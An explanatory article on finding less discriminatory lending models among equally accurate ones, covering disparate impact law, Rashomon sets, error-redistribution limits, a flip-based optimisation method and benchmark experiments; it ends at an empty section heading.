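# Limits on reducing disparate impact by choosing among equally accurate models

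## What does it mean to look for a less discriminatory model?

Lenders, employers and landlords use predictive models to decide whom to accept. A lender's model uses facts such as income and past borrowing to predict whether an applicant will repay, and the lender approves those it expects to repay. Even if the model never receives an applicant's race or sex, the lender may approve one group at a lower rate than another. US civil rights law calls it disparate impact when a rule or model looks neutral but selects a protected group at a lower rate. Disparate treatment is a separate wrong, in which someone intentionally or explicitly bases a decision on a protected characteristic.

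*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024), a law review article by computer scientists and legal scholars, describes model multiplicity, the existence of many models that perform equally well on a task but make different predictions. If some of those models approve men and women at closer rates, a lender can switch to one of them without losing accuracy. Much of the debate about less discriminatory models rests on the seldom stated assumption that each prediction task has one best model, which the article calls false. If that assumption were true, any step toward more equal approval rates would reduce accuracy. It is harder to determine how much disparity a lender can remove by switching models.

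### Selection rates, errors and the legal test

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, here a loan. Disparity is the difference between two groups' selection rates, in percentage points, so a lender that approves 60% of men and 45% of women has a disparity of 15 points. The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the predicted outcome, here repaying. A false positive is an approved applicant who goes on to default, and a false negative is a rejected applicant who would have repaid. (Some credit models predict default instead of repayment, which swaps the two labels.)

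A group's selection rate equals its base rate, plus its false positives as a share of the group, minus its false negatives as a share of the group. If 70% of men would repay, and the lender wrongly rejects 15% of all men and wrongly approves 5%, it approves 60%. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) points out that a perfectly accurate model makes neither error, so its disparity is exactly the gap between the two groups' base rates. If a model's disparity differs from that gap, the difference comes from its errors and how they are distributed between the groups.

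A US disparate impact case against a lender has three steps. A rejected applicant first shows that the lender's practice produces a disparity, for example that it approves women at a lower rate than men. The lender can then plead business necessity, typically by showing that its credit-scoring model predicts default reasonably well. Even if that defence succeeds, the applicant can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, another practice that would serve the lender's goals equally well with less disparate impact. A second scoring model with the same accuracy and a smaller gap in approval rates would qualify.

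The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact claims in a 1971 employment case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and in 2015 it held that the Fair Housing Act allows them too. It has never ruled on whether they are allowed under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers lending in general. For decades federal regulators read that act to include an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reversed this reading in April 2026 with a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which states that the act does not authorise disparate impact liability. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) notes a pending suit in the District of Columbia that seeks to vacate it. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports a further challenge, brought in Massachusetts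 on 29 October. Lending remains the standard example in the technical literature, but lenders' liability for disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act is now in dispute. Mortgage lenders still fall under the Fair Housing Act.

### Why equally accurate models differ

Black and colleagues explain multiplicity with a group of ten people. Suppose the lowest achievable error rate for this group is 10%. A model at that rate misclassifies one person, who could be any of the ten, so ten different models share the same accuracy but each gets a different person wrong. The number of possibilities grows quickly with the size of the group. There are about 17 trillion ways to place ten errors among a hundred people.

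To see the effect on disparity, suppose the ten people are five men, four of whom would repay, and five women, three of whom would. The ten models then fall into the following groups.

| The one person misclassified | Number of models | Men approved | Women approved | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man who would repay | 4 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 points |
| A man who would default | 1 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 40 points |
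| A woman who would repay | 3 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 40 points |
| A woman who would default | 2 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 points |

All ten models are 90% accurate. Six have no disparity and four have a disparity of 40 points. Four of the six avoid disparity by refusing a man who would have repaid, and the other two by lending to a woman who will default. Both errors lower accuracy by the same amount, but a lender may consider the second worse because a default usually costs it more than a missed customer does.

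Black and colleagues' other example is a drawing of two models for a population with equal numbers of men and women. Each model divides a scatter of applicants into approved and rejected regions. Both classify 80% of applicants correctly, but one approves men at a much higher rate than women, while the other approves both groups at the same rate. A lender that considered only accuracy would have no reason to prefer either model.

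Developers can produce different models even with a method such as ordinary least squares regression, which has a single exact solution for a given dataset. They still decide which records to train on and which to hold back for testing and, with related methods, how heavily to penalise complicated solutions. Black and colleagues cite work showing that such choices alone can change a sizeable number of individual predictions.

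### What counts as less discriminatory

A less discriminatory algorithm, or LDA, is a model that performs as well as the baseline model with meaningfully less disparity. The baseline model is the one a developer has or would deploy. Computer scientists have proposed many measures of fairness. Black and colleagues use selection rates because courts look at them in disparate impact cases.

One model "performs as well" as another if the loss of performance is within a tolerance, written ε (epsilon). Researchers on multiplicity sometimes have tiny differences in mind, such as accuracies of 97.8989% and 97.8990%. Black and colleagues count two models as equivalent if the organisation deploying them would treat them as interchangeable. They use accuracy as a stand-in for whatever performance measure suits the task. Laufer and colleagues use a lender's utility, which is the share of good borrowers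 it approves minus the weighted share of bad borrowers it approves, where the weight reflects how much a default hurts.

The definition of an LDA is deliberately narrow. It excludes a model that halves the disparity but loses slightly more than ε in accuracy, although Black and colleagues think the law should sometimes consider such models too.

All the models within the tolerance of the best model, or of some chosen reference model, make up the Rashomon set. The name goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote in 2001 of a "Rashomon effect", after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. In symbols, a model *f* belongs to the set when

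accuracy(*f*) ≥ accuracy(reference) − ε.

Which models count as accurate enough depends on the model they are compared with. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, use the Bayes-optimal classifier, the most accurate classifier possible if the true probability of each outcome given the available features were known. If a lender's goal is accuracy, this classifier approves every applicant whose true chance of repaying exceeds one half. Suppose it is right 85% of the time, the lender's baseline model is right 80% of the time, and ε, the allowed loss in accuracy, is one percentage point. A model then needs at least 79% accuracy to qualify when compared with the baseline, but at least 84% when compared with the Bayes-optimal classifier. The lender's own model would not meet the 84% cut-off.

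### How far the "almost always" claim reaches

Black and colleagues argue that when a model has a disparate impact, an LDA "almost always exists". They reason that models in lending, hiring and housing make many mistakes, which a developer can in principle distribute differently. With unlimited training data, a single model, the Bayes-optimal one, would be best, but real developers have limited data and fall short of it, so several models can tie for the best accuracy achievable in practice. Experiments that estimate the size of the Rashomon set have consistently found large sets for many prediction problems. A developer who never checked for disparity is therefore very unlikely to have chosen the least discriminatory model in a large set. The exceptions are a model with no errors, which is very rare, and a company that chose the least discriminatory model by luck.

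This is an argument from likelihood, and "almost always" is a fair summary of it. *Allocation Multiplicity (2025)*, a later paper on what the Rashomon set can deliver, says more cautiously that LDAs "may exist" for a given model and fairness measure. The argument also shows only that a baseline is probably not the least discriminatory model in its set, and so that another model in the set probably has lower disparity. It does not show that the reduction is large enough to be meaningful, as the definition of an LDA requires.

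It helps to distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some model performs equally well with lower disparity. The case for it is good, and Laufer and colleagues reach a similar result by a different method. They work out which combinations of accuracy and disparity are mathematically possible for a fixed population, and find lower-disparity options in most reasonable settings.

A stronger claim is that a much better model exists, such as one that would cut a 15-point disparity to 5 points. Whether such a model exists depends on the baseline's errors as well as the number of alternatives, because a large set of models could all have similar disparities. Laufer and colleagues write that Black and colleagues acknowledge technical limits here but "don't pin down" where those limits begin.

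A lender most needs to know whether its own developers can find a less discriminatory model, and a proof that one exists does not settle this. Dai and colleagues count every possible way of sorting a list of applicants into approvals and rejections as a model, and they note that ordinary training methods may not be able to produce some of them. Laufer and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results. Black and colleagues write that developers cannot expect to find the least discriminatory model, but that with some effort they can almost certainly find one that is less discriminatory than the baseline.

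They do not promise a large reduction, and they give three reasons. The first is that a developer can redistribute error only so far. A baseline with few errors and a large disparity leaves little room, because the total amount of error an alternative may make, its error budget, is small. They respond that in many settings civil rights law covers, models have both high error rates and high disparity, which "may give developers sufficient room". The evidence they cite is about hiring software. Whether a particular credit model has enough room depends on its error rate, its tolerance and the base rates of the groups it scores.

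The second reason is that nobody knows beforehand which intervention will reduce disparity most. An intervention is any change in how a model is built, from the prediction target to the random seed, and most developers have far more available than they can try. Black and colleagues respond with two searches that succeeded while covering only part of the model-building process. In the first, which involved predicting criminal risk rather than repayment, researchers randomised elements of a single stage and found models with accuracy within 1% of the baseline's and disparity between racial groups more than 10% lower. The second was an independent monitor's review of the online lender Upstart. These successes show that a developer can sometimes do well without knowing the best place to intervene, but not how often a partial search finds nothing useful.

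The third reason is that building and testing alternatives takes resources. Black and colleagues reply that many of the changes that have helped are trivial for most developers to add to their routine. The abridged version of their article, *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024), also concedes that a successful search might take more resources than a developer is willing or able to spend. Even if each change takes little work, a developer can always try one more. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) traces scepticism about such searches to the worry that looking further might always turn up a still less discriminatory model. This worry also matters legally, because Black and colleagues want the law to require a reasonable search before a company deploys a model with a disparate impact,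 and a company under that duty would need to know when it had searched enough.

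## How far can disparity fall if the total error may not rise?

Black and colleagues warn that there is a limit to how far a developer can redistribute error. If we knew which applicants in a fixed population would repay, we could find the exact limit by simple counting. No lender knows this, so the calculation describes a best case. If a combination of accuracy and disparity is impossible with this knowledge, no real developer can achieve it on that population.

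A group's selection rate, again, is its base rate plus its false positives minus its false negatives, each as a share of the group. Subtracting the women's rate from the men's gives

disparity = base-rate gap + (men's false positives − men's false negatives) − (women's false positives − women's false negatives).

Only errors can move disparity away from the base-rate gap, so a model with few errors must stay close to it.

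### A population of 1,000

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for loans, and 300 of the men (60%) and 200 of the women (40%) would repay. A perfect model has a disparity of 20 points. Each person is 0.2% of their group, so each error moves the disparity by 0.2 points.

| Error | Effect on selection rates | Effect on disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a man who would repay | Men's rate falls | −0.2 points |
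| Approve a woman who would default | Women's rate rises | −0.2 points |
| Approve a man who would default | Men's rate rises | +0.2 points |
| Reject a woman who would repay | Women's rate falls | +0.2 points |

A model that makes 40 errors is 96% accurate. Its disparity is 12 points if all 40 errors narrow the gap and 28 points if they all widen it. Models with up to 40 errors can have any disparity between those two values, in steps of 0.2 points. With 100 errors, or 90% accuracy, disparity can range from zero to 40 points. When the two groups are the same size, each percentage point of error can move disparity up to 2 points from the base-rate gap, in either direction.

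Suppose the lender already has a baseline model, and any alternative must make no more errors than the baseline. The baseline's error count then determines the lowest disparity an alternative can have. The largest possible reduction is the baseline's disparity minus that minimum.

| Baseline errors | Baseline disparity | Lowest possible disparity | Largest possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 22 points | 18 points | 4 points |
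| 40 (4%) | 28 points | 12 points | 16 points |
| 40 (4%) | 20 points | 12 points | 8 points |
| 40 (4%) | 12 points | 12 points | none |
| 100 (10%) | 20 points | 0 points | 20 points |

The baseline with 10 errors has the combination that worries Black and colleagues, a low error rate and a large disparity. Such a model can exist only where the base rates are far apart, and here even the best placement of its errors removes only 4 of its 22 points of disparity. The baseline with 40 errors and a disparity of 12 points is far from perfect, but it has no alternative that is less discriminatory because every one of its errors already favours women. That is unlikely to happen unless somebody was aiming for equal approval rates.

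Tolerating some loss of accuracy raises the number of errors an alternative model may make. If the lender accepts a loss of one percentage point, the limit rises from the baseline's 40 errors to 50, and the lowest possible disparity drops from 12 points to 10.

If men and women had equal base rates, a perfect model would have no disparity, and any disparity in a real model would come entirely from its errors. At every level of accuracy, including 100%, some model would then approve men and women at equal rates.

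### Group sizes and a fixed number of loans

Now suppose 800 men and 200 women apply, with the same base rates, so that 480 men and 80 women would repay. Each error among the women changes their selection rate by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.125 points for an error among the men. If the lender also approves 40 women who would default, the women's selection rate rises from 40% to 60% and the disparity disappears. When the groups were equal in size, this took 100 errors. Removing the disparity only by rejecting men who would repay would take 160.

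Eliminating disparity therefore takes the fewest errors when they all fall in the smaller group. The lowest error rate compatible with zero disparity is the base-rate gap multiplied by the smaller group's share of applicants. For a 20-point gap, this is 10% when the groups are equal in size and 4% when the smaller group is a fifth of applicants.

Those 40 extra approvals raise the number of loans from 560 to 600, which a lender with a fixed amount to lend may be unable to afford. An employer with a fixed number of vacancies faces the same constraint. If the total must stay at 560, then for every additional woman the lender approves, it must reject a man who would repay. Each such pair of errors narrows the disparity by 0.625 points, so closing the gap takes 32 pairs, or 64 errors, and the lender ends up approving 56% of each group. In the population with equal groups, holding approvals fixed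 requires no extra errors, because 50 errors of each kind close the gap just as 100 of one kind do.

### Theorem 1 of Laufer and colleagues

A count of errors treats a bad loan and a lost customer as equally costly, which few lenders would accept. It can also make a useless model look good. If 95% of men and 90% of women would repay, and equal numbers of each apply, a lender that approves everyone is 92.5% accurate and has no disparity.

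Laufer and colleagues avoid this by using a lender's utility, which in symbols is

U = TPR − λ × FPR.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good borrowers that the lender approves, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad borrowers that it approves, and λ (lambda) is the weight on bad loans. A perfect model has a utility of 1. Approving everybody gives a utility of 1 − λ, which is zero when λ is 1.

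They then plot every possible model as a point, with disparity on the horizontal axis and utility on the vertical. The population contains four kinds of people, since each group has members who would repay and members who would default. A model approves some share of each kind, and those four shares determine its disparity and utility. The possible points fill a polygon, with the perfect model at the top. This assumes the lender may use lotteries, such as approving 30% of one kind at random. Without lotteries, the possible points form a dense grid within the polygon, and moving to a neighbouring point means changing the decision about one person.

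Theorem 1 concerns the part of the polygon where disparity is zero. Let group 1 be the group with the higher base rate. Write n₁ and n₂ for the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ for the total numbers of people who would repay and default, and BR₁ and BR₂ for the base rates. The threshold is

U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (BR₁ − BR₂).

A model with zero disparity and at least the baseline's utility exists if and only if the baseline's utility is no higher than U*.

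The proof starts from the perfect model and looks for the cheapest way to close the gap. Approving a defaulter in group 1 or rejecting a good borrower in group 2 lowers utility and widens the disparity, so neither helps. Two useful errors remain:

- Rejecting a good borrower in group 1 lowers utility by 1/n₊ and disparity by 1/n₁. Its price is n₁/n₊ units of utility per unit of disparity.
- Approving a defaulter in group 2 lowers utility by λ/n₋ and disparity by 1/n₂. Its price is λn₂/n₋.

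For each kind of error, the loss per unit of the gap closed stays constant as errors accumulate, and there are always enough people for either kind to close the whole gap alone. The smallest total loss is therefore the lower of these two rates multiplied by the whole base-rate gap, and subtracting it from 1 gives U*.

In the population with two groups of 500, exactly 500 people would repay and 500 would default. With λ = 1, both error weights are 1, so U* is 0.8. A model with 100 errors also has a utility of 1 − 100/500 = 0.8, matching the earlier count. With 800 men and 200 women, the weights are about 1.43 for rejecting a man who would repay and 0.45 for approving a woman who would default. U* is then about 0.91, the utility of a model whose only errors are 40 loans to women who would default.

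The choice of λ can change the result considerably. In the example with equal groups, a baseline whose only errors are 50 bad loans has an error rate of 5%, which is too low for zero disparity when all errors count equally. If λ is 5, however, its utility is only 0.5, while U* is still 0.8. The lender could switch to a model that makes no bad loans and rejects 100 men who would repay. That model would make twice as many errors, but they would cost the lender less, and it would approve both groups at the same rate.

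That switch equalises approval rates by turning away creditworthy men, without giving any more women a loan. Approving women who will default can damage their finances as well as the lender's. The first version of *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) proves that an alternative can lower disparity and preserve the lender's utility while leaving consumers worse off, including members of the disadvantaged group. This can happen when borrowers and lenders weigh defaults differently. The paper also shows that a beneficial alternative may exist even when a harmful one does, and that requiring the alternative to protect consumers makes the search only slightly harder.

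Lotteries matter mainly in small populations. Laufer and colleagues illustrate the polygon with an example of 50 people, in which group 1 has 15 good borrowers among 35 members and group 2 has 5 among 15. With λ = 1, the utility threshold is about 0.95, but the lender can reach it only by using a lottery that approves an average of 1.43 defaulters from group 2. Without a lottery, the best model with equal selection rates approves 14 people from group 1 and 6 from group 2, for a utility of about 0.92.

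### The lowest disparity above the threshold

When the baseline's utility is above U*, zero disparity would cost the lender something, but a smaller reduction may still be free. Theorem 1 includes a formula for the lowest disparity available in this case, and it appears to contain a misprint. With h⁰ for the baseline, h* for the perfect model, h′ for the alternative and Δ for disparity, the formula reads

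Δ(h′) = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (Δ(h*) − Δ(h⁰)).

For the equal groups with λ = 1 and the baseline with 40 errors and a disparity of 28 points, the formula gives 1 − (0.20 − 0.28) = 1.08. That is a disparity of 108 points, which is impossible. The 2024 version and its retitled 2025 successor both print the formula this way.

The correct expression follows from the proof. Between the perfect model and the best model with zero disparity, the upper edge of the polygon is a straight line, because the cheapest error has a constant price. Writing *m* for that price, the highest utility available at disparity Δ is

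U = 1 − m × (Δ(h*) − Δ).

The right-hand side has the same form as the printed formula, which therefore calculates a utility where it should calculate a disparity. Setting U equal to the baseline's utility and solving for Δ gives

lowest disparity = (BR₁ − BR₂) − (1 − U(h⁰))/m.

The 40-error baseline has a utility of 0.92, so the lowest disparity is 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12, matching the 12 points found by counting. The expression gives zero when the utility is exactly U*, as it should. It does not include the baseline's own disparity, which is consistent with the earlier finding that the lowest possible disparity depends only on the baseline's performance.

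The 2024 version defines the false positive rate as a share of the whole population, but the theorem holds only if it is a share of the people who would default. The later version uses this standard definition. Its proof has a smaller error, dividing by n₊ instead of n₋ in the expression for how much a bad loan reduces utility, but the value it derives is correct.

### A bound on the two groups' error rates

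Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, had earlier proved a related limit that does not involve group sizes or the costs of different errors. If a model selects both groups at the same rate, then

error rate of group 1 + error rate of group 2 ≥ base-rate gap.

A group's selection rate can differ from its base rate by no more than the group's error rate. If two groups have equal selection rates, their error rates must therefore add up to at least the gap between their base rates, so at least one group's error rate is at least half that gap. If some disparity in selection rates remains, the error rates must add up to at least the base-rate gap minus that disparity.

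Each way of reaching zero disparity in the worked example meets this bound exactly.

| Population | Errors | Men's error rate | Women's error rate | Sum | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 men, 500 women | 100 men rejected | 20% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| 800 men, 200 women | 40 women approved | 0% | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| 800 men, 200 women, approvals fixed | 32 men rejected, 32 women approved | 4% | 16% | 20% | 6.4% |

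The overall error rate changes even though the sum of the two groups' error rates stays the same. Zhao and Gordon point out that their bound gives both groups' error rates equal weight, regardless of group size, so the overall error rate can stay small while a minority group's is large. A lender that tracks only overall accuracy could miss that it now misjudges one woman in five.

### How often does the limit bind?

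Laufer and colleagues think the mathematical limit is "unlikely to be binding in practice", because it constrains only models that are already highly accurate. They doubt that a company could use it as a defence in court. Black and colleagues likewise expect models covered by civil rights law to have plenty of error to redistribute.

Adult, a standard research dataset drawn from the 1994 US census, supports this view. The task is to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. In Zhao and Gordon's version, 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women do, a gap of 19.7 points. Women are about a third of the sample, so by a simple calculation, zero disparity requires an error rate of at least 6.4%. Zhao and Gordon's ordinary neural network had an error rate of 15.7%, well over twice that minimum.

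However, the accuracy at which the limit binds depends on the population. With two groups of equal size and a base-rate gap of 40 points, zero disparity requires a 20% error rate. A model with a 15% error rate, about the same as the one trained on Adult, could not get disparity below 10 points. The view that the limit rarely binds is most convincing when the minority group is small and the base-rate gap is modest. A lender can calculate whether the limit binds for a particular model from the model's error rate, the group sizes and the base rates, if it has reliable estimates of all three.

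A more serious reservation, which Laufer and colleagues acknowledge, is that no reasonable model can reach some points in the polygon. They caution that their theorem does not guarantee that models with zero disparity are always available or easy to find. The counting argument lets the lender choose which person each error falls on. But a real model bases its decisions on features such as income and past borrowing, and it must treat people with identical features alike. If a developer loosens a rule to approve more women, some of the newly approved applicants will be men.

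Suppose such a change in the population of 1,000 approves 18 more applicants who would default, 10 women and 8 men. These errors narrow the disparity by 0.4 points, but would narrow it by 3.6 if all 18 applicants were women. The lender could target women more precisely by giving the model each applicant's sex, but that risks disparate treatment. The lender also knows only each applicant's chance of repaying, so it cannot identify who will default. Even with full information, finding the exact minimum disparity is computationally hard.

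Developers also keep models fairly simple so that they work on new applicants. Laufer and colleagues note in the 2024 version of their paper that this generally leaves the models far from the polygon's edges. Zhao and Gordon's experiment on Adult gives a sense of the distance. They trained a second network to predict a person's sex from the first network's internal representation of the data, and penalised the first network when the predictions were correct. A larger penalty weight pushes the first network harder to discard information about sex.

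| Weight on the penalty | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

The counting argument implies that some model with the original 15.7% error has no disparity. None of the penalised networks matched the original's accuracy, so none qualifies as a less discriminatory algorithm with a tolerance of zero. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the network with a weight of 5 qualifies, and it removes 15.7 of the 18.9 points of disparity. Its two error rates sum to 29.5%, while the lower bound for its remaining disparity is 16.5%, and the 13 points of error above that bound did not, on balance, narrow the gap.

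Laufer and colleagues tried a much simpler approach. They trained 100 models on random resamples of the data or with new random seeds, and kept the one with the lowest disparity. On their version of Adult, this lowered disparity by 0.6 to 4.5 points compared with the average retrained model, depending on the type of model. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan records, they found no statistically significant reduction, which they attribute to the small sample and an already tiny starting disparity. The method explores only a small share of the possible models, so these figures underestimate what a determined developer could achieve.

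More recent experiments with retraining are somewhat more encouraging. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, models retrained on small subsets of the data varied much more in disparity than in accuracy on many datasets. Where that holds, a developer can meaningfully reduce disparity without getting close to the edge of the polygon.

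## Which errors can a developer move when outcomes are uncertain?

A real lender knows at most each applicant's probability of repaying, so it has much less freedom to choose which errors it makes than it would if it knew who would repay.

Suppose 100 applicants look identical to a lender, and each has an 80% chance of repaying. If the lender approves them all, it expects 20 to default, an error rate of 20%. If it knew which 20 would default, it could reject them and make 20 errors on other applicants of its choice without raising its error rate. Without that knowledge, each rejection replaces a decision that has a 20% chance of being wrong with one that has an 80% chance, which adds 0.6 expected errors. The lender therefore can't move any of its errors without raising its expected error rate.

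### Error from noise and error from a poor model

Even the Bayes-optimal classifier makes errors, because two people with identical applications can have different outcomes. A developer can reduce this error, called noise, only by collecting more informative facts about applicants. Ordinary models make further errors because their developers had too little data or chose an unsuitable method.

If the best possible classifier is right 85% of the time and the baseline 80%, then 15 of the baseline's 20 percentage points of error come from noise in the outcomes and 5 come from the model. A developer could choose another model that avoids some of those 5 points of error, gives up the same amount of accuracy on decisions that narrow the disparity, and still matches the baseline's 80%. If a lender's baseline is already Bayes-optimal, the lender can give up only as much accuracy as the tolerance ε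 allows.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction. It measures aleatoric discrimination by the best accuracy that any classifier could reach under a fairness requirement, given perfect knowledge of the population. Epistemic discrimination is the gap between that limit and an actual classifier's accuracy under the same requirement. With enough data, the best existing methods came close to the limit on standard datasets such as Adult, so better algorithms would add little there. The limit was much lower when the groups' records had different patterns of missing information. A lender with such records may gain more from improving them than from a better algorithm.

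The distinction weakens one of Black and colleagues' replies, that models in areas civil rights law covers often have high error rates and so leave room to redistribute error. Two populations can have the same lowest possible error rate, say 20%, even though only one leaves room to redistribute error without adding to it. In the first, every applicant has either an 80% or a 20% chance of repaying, so changing any of the most accurate decisions adds 0.6 expected errors. In the second, 60% of applicants are certain to repay or certain to default, and the other 40% have even odds. The lender can change its decisions on that 40% without adding expected errors.

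### The cost of changing one decision

Dai and colleagues turn this reasoning into a method for finding the lowest disparity within a given tolerance. They start from the decisions of the Bayes-optimal classifier and describe every other model by the people whose decisions it changes. They call each change a flip.

For a person with probability *p* of repaying, the Bayes-optimal decision is right with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. The flipped decision is right with the smaller of the two probabilities. A flip therefore lowers the expected number of correct decisions by

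cost = |2*p* − 1|.

Flipping the Bayes-optimal decision adds zero expected errors for an applicant with even odds of repaying, 0.2 for one with a 60% chance, and 0.8 for one with a 90% chance. With *N* applicants, a model's expected accuracy is below the Bayes-optimal accuracy by the total expected errors its flips add, divided by *N*. The model is in the Rashomon set if that total is at most *N* × ε, the error budget.

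Dai and colleagues use probabilities here instead of observed outcomes because a model judged on outcomes could look better than the best possible model by luck. For example, it might approve someone with a 30% chance of repaying who happened to repay.

Finding the fairest model is then a knapsack problem, the task of packing the most valuable items into a bag that can carry only so much weight. Each possible flip is an item, its cost is its weight, and its value is the amount by which it narrows the disparity. If the classifier approves men at the higher rate, only two kinds of flip have any value. Rejecting an approved man narrows the disparity by 1 divided by the number of men, and approving a rejected woman narrows it by 1 divided by the number of women. The method has four steps:

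1. Sort the approved men by the cost of rejecting them, and the rejected women by the cost of approving them.
2. Flip as many of the cheapest men as the budget allows, and spend anything left on the cheapest women.
3. Undo the most expensive flip among the men, spend the freed budget on more women, and note the new disparity. Repeat until no man is flipped.
4. Keep the combination with the lowest disparity, and stop flipping if the disparity reaches zero.

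Knapsack problems are generally hard to solve exactly, but this one is easy because every useful flip within a group has the same value. The best flips in each group are therefore always the ones that reduce accuracy the least.

### An example with 100 applicants

Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply, and the Bayes-optimal classifier's approval rate is 20 points higher for men. Flipping one decision, either to approve a woman or to reject a man, narrows the gap by 2 points, so closing it takes ten flips. If ε is 0.5%, the budget is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 expected errors.

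In one version of this population, many people have close to even odds of repaying, and the flips that narrow the gap with the fewest added errors add 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on to the expected number of errors. The first flip rejects an approved man with a 51% chance of repaying, the second approves a rejected woman with a 48% chance, and the third rejects an approved man with a 53% chance. Six flips add 0.42 expected errors in total, and a seventh would bring the total to 0.56, which is over the lender's limit. With six flips, the gap falls to 8 points. All ten flips would add 1.1 expected errors, which requires an ε of 1.1%.

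In another version of the example, the approved men all have a 70% chance of repaying and the rejected women all have a 30% chance. Each changed decision that would narrow the gap then adds 0.4 expected errors, so the lender can change only one within its accuracy limit, and the gap stays at 18 points.

| ε | Budget | Gap left, many people near even odds | Gap left, every flip costs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
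| 0.1% | 0.1 | 16 points | 20 points |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 8 points | 18 points |
| 1% | 1.0 | 2 points | 16 points |
| 1.1% | 1.1 | 0 points | 16 points |
| 2% | 2.0 | 0 points | 10 points |
| 4% | 4.0 | 0 points | 0 points |

When many applicants have close to even odds of repaying, the first half of the reduction in disparity lowers accuracy by 0.3 and the second half lowers it by 0.8. The lender first changes its decisions on the applicants it is least sure about, so each further reduction in disparity lowers accuracy more.

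### A separate cut-off for each group

The best decisions to flip are approvals of men whose chances are just above one half and rejections of women whose chances are just below it. This amounts to setting a higher cut-off for men than for women. In the version with many people near even odds, an ε of 0.5% corresponds to cut-offs of 56% for men and 44% for women.

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give the general rule, which builds on earlier proofs. If *t* is the size of the correction, the cut-offs are

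- ½ + *t* / (2 × share of applicants) for the group with the higher selection rate
- ½ − *t* / (2 × share of applicants) for the other group.

If women are a fifth of applicants, their cut-off moves four times as far as the men's. Changing decisions in the smaller group narrows the gap with less loss of accuracy, as it does when outcomes are known.

A cut-off of one half treats bad loans and lost customers as equally costly. Most lenders instead approve only applicants with, say, at least a 90% chance of repaying. Sharma and colleagues also analyse a cost-weighted version of the rule, in which flipping a decision costs more the further the applicant's chance of repaying is from the lender's cut-off. A lender with a 90% cut-off therefore loses least by flipping decisions for applicants with chances near 90%, and its room to reduce disparity depends on how many of them there are.

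### Experiments on German Credit, Adult and Heritage Health

Dai and colleagues applied the method to the Adult dataset, to German Credit, which classes loan applicants as high or low risk, and to Heritage Health, which records whether patients spend any days in hospital in a given year. They compared women with men in Adult and German Credit, and people over 60 with younger people in Heritage Health.

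Nobody knows the true probabilities for these people, so the researchers estimated them with logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features to produce a probability. They divided each dataset into five parts and made predictions for each part with a model trained on the other four. They treated the resulting predictions as Bayes-optimal, then compared three ways of choosing another model for 20 values of ε between 0.1% and 2%:

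- **Direct optimisation** solves the knapsack problem.
- **Random sampling** draws from every possible set of decisions within the budget. The procedure goes through the people in random order, again and again, and tosses a coin for each flip the budget allows. It produced 950 models for each ε.
- **Ordinary linear models** are what a company might train without thinking about disparity. The researchers fitted 1,000 logistic regressions with randomly chosen settings and kept those within ε.

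The table shows when direct optimisation removed the whole disparity. For comparison, it includes the accuracy of a rule that makes the same prediction for everyone. This accuracy is calculated from the base rates and group sizes.

| Dataset | People | Accuracy of the estimated best model | Accuracy of one prediction for everybody | ε at which disparity vanished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 73.7% | 70.0% | under 0.5% |
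| Adult | 46,443 | 84.4% | 75.5% | slightly over 2% |
| Heritage Health | 184,308 | 86.2% | 85.8% | under 0.5% |

In the Adult dataset, a developer who knew the outcomes would need an error rate of only about 6.4% to eliminate the disparity, so a model with an error rate of 15.6% could do so without losing accuracy. When the developer has only probabilities, eliminating the disparity lowers accuracy by more than two percentage points.

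The German Credit result is the most encouraging. At an ε of 0.4%, the fairest model changed the decisions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men and left no disparity. Since every flip narrowed the gap, these shares imply a starting disparity of about 15 percentage points. They also imply about 59 flips, which together could add at most 4 expected errors, or less than 0.07 each. The predicted probabilities for the people flipped were therefore, on average, within about 3.5 percentage points of even odds. German Credit has many such people, so removing its disparity added few expected errors.

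The Heritage Health result is weaker evidence than it seems. Few patients go to hospital in a given year, so a rule that predicts no hospital days for anybody is only about 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the model, and it has no disparity. A developer could get most or all of the reported result by using that rule instead of the model. Dai and colleagues repeated the experiments with probabilities from XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, which was 88.8% accurate on this dataset. The same rule is 3 points less accurate than XGBoost, and they still found very similar results, so the repeat is better evidence than the original.

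### Why random models did worse

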